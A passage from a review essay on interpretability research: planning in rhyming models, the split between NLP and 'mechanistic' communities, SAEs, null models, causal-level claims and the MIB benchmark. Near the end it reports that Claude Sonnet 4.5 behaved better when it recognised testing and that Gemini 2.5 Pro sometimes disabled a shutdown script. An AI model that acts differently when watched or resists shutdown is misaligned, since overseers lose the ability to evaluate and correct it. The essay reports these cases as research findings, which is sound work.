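*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used probes and activation patching instead of transcoders. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested, a probe could decode the coming rhyme at the newline after a couplet's first line, but only Gemma used the rhyme information there. Replacing the newline's activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme switched 63% of Gemma-3-27B's second lines to the new rhyme at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The same patch had almost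 no effect at any layer in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although patching the last word of the first line worked well.

Up to about layer 30, Gemma also depended on the first line's last word. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which carried enough information to the newline to produce the new rhyme 57% of the time. The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma and the other two models is far too large to be due to the choice of layer. The result concerns only the final rhyme and doesn't show whether Gemma writes the rest of the line to reach it.

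*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that a feature for words rhyming with "night" in Gemma2 9B is also active on the newline after the first line, but not on the newline after the completed couplet. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active on the newline after the first line, and steering the rhyme from that position does not work in Llama.

### A replication that moved

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally presented a sharp peak in steering effects in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of Haiku's planning site. A correction in July explained that the peak was at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. The same intervention at the newline, Haiku's planning site, had no effect.

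In a larger study that September, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) showed that the peak had been misleading, because random features also had their greatest effect at the final token, where an intervention acts directly on the next word. A single peak therefore shows where steering has the most effect, which may not be where the model makes a decision.

Jacopin next ended the prompts at the newline, so that the models had to write the whole line, and sampled 8,640 lines across four combinations of model and transcoder. In one combination, the injected word opened 703 of 720 lines with steering and none without it. The number of lines ending in the intended rhyme group rose from 21 to 38, but most of the increase came from lines that ended in the injected word itself. Without those lines, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference that chance could easily explain.

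The transcoder might still have missed the features that represent a plan. Jacopin had chosen features by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from an answer. Patching a whole activation does not require finding features, so Jacopin replaced Gemma 2 2B's newline activation, at every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that required a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch (*p* = 0.12). Jacopin describes the newline plan as "not recovered" in these models rather than refuted, because Haiku is probably far larger.

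Size alone cannot explain the pattern, because Llama-3.1-70B lacks the newline mechanism that Ma and Rui found in the much smaller Gemma-3-27B. Their result makes the Haiku finding more credible as an account of one way a model can rhyme. It also means a graph from one model is not reliable evidence of how another model does the same task.

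## Two research communities and rival proposals for a common standard

In 2018, researchers compared probes on trained networks with probes on random ones, and in 2025 others made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The work was repeated partly for technical reasons and partly because, for several years, two groups studied the insides of language models without reading much of each other's work. The groups also held different views about what counted as good evidence.

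### How "mechanistic" became the name of a community

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the older group to about 2016, when researchers in natural language processing began to publish analyses of linguistic structure in networks. The group's main workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018, and the Association for Computational Linguistics added an interpretability track to its conference in 2020. Much of the work on probes and attention maps came from this group.

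Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in research on images. It first appeared publicly in the series of articles that he and others at OpenAI began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*. Interpreting an image classifier then mostly meant drawing saliency maps, which researchers increasingly distrusted, and Olah wanted a name that set the study of circuits apart. Some of these researchers later moved to Anthropic, where they turned to language models in 2021. They compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

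That goal was new in image research, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that it continued existing work in language research. In their account, the newcomers differed more in culture than in method. Many came from outside the field, drawn by the argument that language models might threaten humanity and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many academics did not know that this community was growing.

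When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, academics complained that they were reinventing old tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one 2023 paper ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe list three debates that recurred, and the history of the methods includes examples of each.

| Disputed question | Earlier case | Later case |
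|---|---|---|
| Is a correlation enough, or does the claim need an intervention? | Amnesic probing of BERT (2020) | Calls to validate SAE features by intervening on them (2024) |
| Can a single unit or direction carry a concept? | The re-test of the sentiment neuron (2019) | SAE features that split or absorb one another (2023–2025) |
| How flexible may the tool that reads the activations be? | Control tasks for probes (2019) | Non-linear maps that match any algorithm (2025) |

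Meanwhile the label "mechanistic" lost its technical meaning. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, the editing work that had made patching well known. Researchers returned to gradient-based attribution, which the term was meant to exclude, as a fast way to search for circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, any research on a network's internals, the work of the newer community, and all interpretability research. Only the first and narrowest meaning requires a causal test, so readers can tell little about a paper's evidence from the label. By 2024 many in the older group had adopted it, partly because students and funders were looking for it.

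This is a history by participants. Wiegreffe had co-written one of the main papers in the attention debate, and most of the complaints it quotes are academics' posts on social media. But it also credits the newcomers with the field's popularity and with moving from studying single attention heads to studying how pairs of heads interact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey which Saphra co-wrote, describes the same events more mildly, as scattered communities converging under one name.

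### Striking patterns and the spread of SAEs

The newer community also had a reason for distrusting the summary metrics that academic reviewers like. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that a single number is most useful when scientists are choosing between a few known hypotheses. Interpretability researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to consider, and a summary number leaves out most of the information that might suggest one. Olah and Jermyn think some papers imitate rigour by inventing a metric and measuring it very carefully, without showing that it tracks the property of interest. In their own work, a change to SAE training looked promising on summary statistics until they inspected the features.

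Their alternative is to look for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that neither noise nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope did not need error bars. They cite the weights between curve detectors in an image classifier as an example from neural networks. They add that such a pattern remains notable even if the researcher looked at hundreds of dull cases first.

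Olah and Jermyn concede that it is very easy to fool oneself this way, and that a saliency map can look highly structured because the original photograph was structured. A researcher therefore has to rule out every other source of the structure. For language models, the text itself is one such source, since SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also find features that look interpretable. Ruling it out requires a control baseline, so their standard, applied strictly, is close to the one their critics want. Meeting the standard still does not settle most claims of the form "C does X", because these are interpretations. Olah and Jermyn say that something is clearly there in the curve-detector weights, but that one could argue over its interpretation.

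SAEs became the main test of this way of working. The evidence in the first results was mostly inspected features and striking demonstrations, and much follow-up work appeared within months. Some academics who had developed rival methods hold that the field converged on SAEs before SAEs had a record of success, and that negative results mattered only once prominent SAE researchers reported them. These critics stood to gain if SAEs compared poorly with their own methods, but the early steering work lacked strong baselines, which supports their first claim.

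The interpretability team at Google DeepMind gives a different account in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. The team says it took up SAEs because they might have given an interpretable description of any activation. It admits that it learned little about whether they did in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, because it was measuring reconstruction and sparsity. It says that testing SAEs on practical tasks later convinced it that the benefits did not justify the field's investment. It still rates SAEs highly for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

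The team also thanks several outside researchers for making its points earlier. This is some evidence against the view that outsiders had little influence, though acknowledgments from late 2025 don't show that anyone listened in 2024. A reader's comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* blames a culture of "genius worship" for the method's long dominance and calls the outcome foreseeable. None of these accounts measures who influenced whom, and the publication dates don't show it either, since AxBench and the DeepMind team's negative results both appeared in 2025.

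### Comparing an explanation with a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. The paper is named after a brain-imaging study of a dead salmon, which produced false positives because it tested many small brain regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 1,000 unrelated quantities at the 5% level, about 50 will pass by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 must reach 0.005%.

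The paper deliberately repeats this mistake on a BERT model with random weights. It averages each layer's activations over a sentence, finds the directions along which they vary most, and marks those that correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at the 5% level. Some directions pass, though according to the paper they probably wouldn't survive a correction.

A statistical correction would not help with many interpretability results, because they are not flukes. For example, a probe on an untrained network can predict negative reviews by picking out words such as "dreadful". That result would pass a stricter threshold, and more data would only make it more significant. Because the claim is about what the network learned, researchers should compare the probe with a control baseline, which the paper calls a null model, rather than with chance.

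A researcher might run the same analysis on the trained network and on 20 networks with random weights. If the trained network were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of getting the highest score. Researchers can use other null models to test narrower claims. Randomising one block of layers, for example, tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned.

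*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar. An explanation can beat every random network and still be one of several that fit equally well. To make that problem precise, the paper asks researchers to state which questions *q* about the network an explanation *e* should answer, which explanations they would accept, and how they score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation is then

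*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(the network's true answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives),

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one of the accepted candidates has the lowest error.

The three-unit network from the start shows why the choice of questions matters. Its output is 1 when *h*₁ + *h*₂ ≥ 1, and both units equal *a*. If the only question is what the network outputs on ordinary inputs, "the output copies *h*₁" and "the output copies *h*₂" both have zero error. Both fail if researchers also ask what happens when *a* = 1 and one of the two units is set to zero, because each wrongly predicts that zeroing the unit it names will flip the output. "The output is 1 if either unit is active" answers both questions correctly. When the available questions cannot distinguish between the candidate explanations, the paper recommends that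 researchers report all of them, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of picking one.

Nobody can list the candidates for a language model, and the paper concedes that researchers do not know in advance which interventions would tell redundant pathways apart. The part of the proposal that goes beyond random baselines is therefore hard to carry out on language models, where it matters most. Researchers can also choose questions on which their favoured explanation does best, although they would have to do so openly. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, so it still allows much of what Olah and Jermyn defend.

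### Matching a claim to a causal level

Joshi and colleagues start from the wording of claims. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, and hold that evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next. In their example, *h* is a layer's activation and *h*′ is its replacement.

| Level | Question about refusal | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|---|
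| Association | Does *h* predict whether the model refuses? | *P*(refusal given *h*) with *P*(refusal) |
| Intervention | Does setting the activation to *h*′ change how often it refuses? | *P*(refusal after setting *h*′) with *P*(refusal) |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this harmful prompt. Would *h*′ have made it refuse? | The actual answer with the answer the same prompt would have had |

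A probe tests only for association. An intervention gives an average effect over prompts, which can hide its effect on each one. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful prompts, and 70 after an intervention. The intervention may have turned 30 answers into refusals and changed nothing else, or it may have turned all 60 answers into refusals and 30 of the 40 refusals into answers. Someone who wants to know whether the intervention would have stopped a particular attack needs to know which of these happened.

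Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for neural networks. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but an experimenter can run a network twice on the same prompt, with the same random choices, and change only the activation. In the example above, comparing the 100 pairs of answers would show whether the counterfactual claim is true. It is still difficult to decide what else to hold fixed and to show that *h*′ stands for a concept such as harmfulness. The paper's open questions include when activation patching amounts to a counterfactual.

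Their point about concepts does not depend on the levels. Suppose one autoencoder represents sound with one number for speech, *s*, and one for music, *m*. Another could store *s* + *m* and *s* − *m*, then recover *s* and *m* by halving the sum and difference of the stored numbers. Both reconstruct the sound perfectly, so reconstruction error cannot show which numbers should be labelled "speech" and "music". Preferring sparse codes may favour one version but does not guarantee a unique answer. The researcher needs either data in which speech and music vary separately or further assumptions, and should state which.

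Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often the wording implies more than the evidence supports. They assigned a level to each method and another to the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates". About half the claims could be read as claiming more than the method supports. This is a pilot study, and it counts possible misreadings, not false findings. An author who writes "encodes" may mean only that a probe can read the property, which is a common use of the word. Still, if half of all claims can be read two ways, readers cannot tell from the sentence alone what an experiment showed.

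### A shared benchmark

Neither proposal establishes which method works best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on the same models and tasks, with a public leaderboard and a private test set. The tasks were indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

One track of the benchmark tests how well methods find circuits. The score of a circuit *C* is the share of the full model's behaviour that it restores:

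*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)).

*m* is a logit difference, *N* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Because a method can produce circuits of any size, the benchmark measures *f* for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and computes the area between the resulting curve and *f* = 1. A perfect method scores 0. A method whose circuits restored nothing until they contained the whole model would score about 0.75, because the benchmark tests no sizes between 50% and 100%. Random circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 scored 0.75.

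Exact patching, which tests every connection separately, scored 0.02 there, and a fast gradient approximation scored 0.03. In Qwen-2.5, exact patching scored 0.49, worse than the approximation at 0.16 and a refined version of it at 0.03. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran the slow exact method on too few examples. They also note that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

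The score gives most of its weight to large circuits, although small circuits are the ones people can hope to understand. Circuits with less than 10% of the connections cover only a tenth of the range, so failing completely at those sizes adds about 0.1 to the score.

The other track tests whether a method can find a variable that the researcher has specified. In a multiple-choice question, the model might first work out the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. Suppose the answer to one question is D, the fourth of the options A, B, C and D, and the answer to another is Q, the second of the options P, Q, R and S. Patching the position from the second question into the first should produce B, while patching the letter should produce Q. The table shows the percentage of patches that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers. "Position" is the position of the right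 answer, and "carry" is the carried 1 in addition problems.

| What the researchers patched | Position, colours, Gemma-2 | Position, science, Gemma-2 | Position, science, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) | 79 | 76 | 74 | 52 |
| Selected ordinary dimensions | 56 | 63 | 69 | 52 |
| Selected SAE features | 48 | 54 | 55 | 41 |
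| The whole activation vector | 43 | 43 | 47 | 35 |

SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations, which SAEs were supposed to improve on. This comparison is reasonably fair, because the same procedure selected both the dimensions and the features. DAS has an advantage over both, since it learns its directions by maximising the measure that the table reports. It can also find pathways that a network never normally uses, so a high score does not prove that the model works as described.

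A benchmark also fixes in advance what counts as success, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. This track requires researchers to name the variable first, whereas the main appeal of SAEs was that they removed that requirement. The result is strong evidence against using general-purpose SAEs to locate a known variable, but it provides no evidence about whether they can suggest unknown ones. Olah and Jermyn would add that a fixed metric can mislead a young field. Without one, though, methods compete on reputation, and a benchmark at least lets an unknown group show that a famous method is no better than the simplest alternative. The published version of *MIB* also treats the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress.

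### Success on a chosen task

Google DeepMind proposed judging interpretability research by what it achieves. Under this proposal, researchers should start with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. They should try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and build something more complicated only if those fail.

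The team's leading example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's existing safety tests and had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not provide a better one. Nanda (2025) used the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that a simple method can beat a complex one.

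In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation is well tested, but it doesn't describe any component of the network. The pragmatic standard partly shifts the question from what a component does to how to predict or change behaviour.

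Even when a project does work with internals, success on a task can have several explanations. The rise to 8% could mean that the model no longer noticed the tests, or that the intervention made it less careful in general. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty of such work. It also warns that a lie detector might score perfectly by catching only models that write "I should lie now". Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would solve the proxy but fail on the real goal. In their view, the pragmatic approach therefore still needs identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which is otherwise sympathetic to the approach, notes that a practical benchmark without a null model can be as misleading as any other.

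One commenter on the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. In an appendix, *A Pragmatic Vision* concedes that this might be right and that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but argues that too many researchers already do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to keeping the tools of interpretability while judging them by a downstream metric.

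The retreat from complete reverse-engineering is easy to overstate. Wiblin wrote in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The DeepMind team was more cautious in its own post, calling it one bet among several that might still succeed with more time.

### A scorecard, and what papers do

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask whether interpretability could help evaluate models. They argue that its claims would first have to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they grade four families of methods. Concept bottlenecks are networks trained to pass their decisions through concepts that experts have labelled.

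| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

No method passes all three. SAEs get a "no" for reproducibility, which fits the finding that different training runs learn different features. Attention gets a "no" for falsifiability, which is harder to accept because Jain and Wallace tested the claim that attention weights explain a prediction and found evidence against it. The grades cover whole families of methods, but falsifiability is a property of particular claims. For example, a test can refute the claim that an attention head copies names, but it can't refute a heat map presented without a claim.

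*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) checks individual studies rather than grading methods. It uses AI agents to check whether 30 pieces of interpretability research, by people and by AI systems, are coherent and reproducible, and whether their findings generalise. Such checks can catch a result that disappears when someone reruns the code, but they are less suited to detecting that another explanation would have fitted equally well.

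Recent papers follow the less demanding recommendations more often. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 include controls that were rare a decade earlier. Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random SAEs, Jacopin steered with random features, and Méloux and colleagues repeated a circuit search on 100 resampled datasets. But these studies set out to test earlier claims, so they are not typical. Practice varies even among re-tests, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reported a single run per experiment. Lin and Liu's audit of ten papers and the pilot study of 186 claims both suggest that authors often don't state how strong a claim is meant to be, although doing so would take no extra work. None of the studies discussed here lists all the explanations its evidence allows, except in very small networks.

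The field has not agreed on a standard. Barez and colleagues describe its standards as still evolving and propose another framework for evaluating claims on five dimensions.
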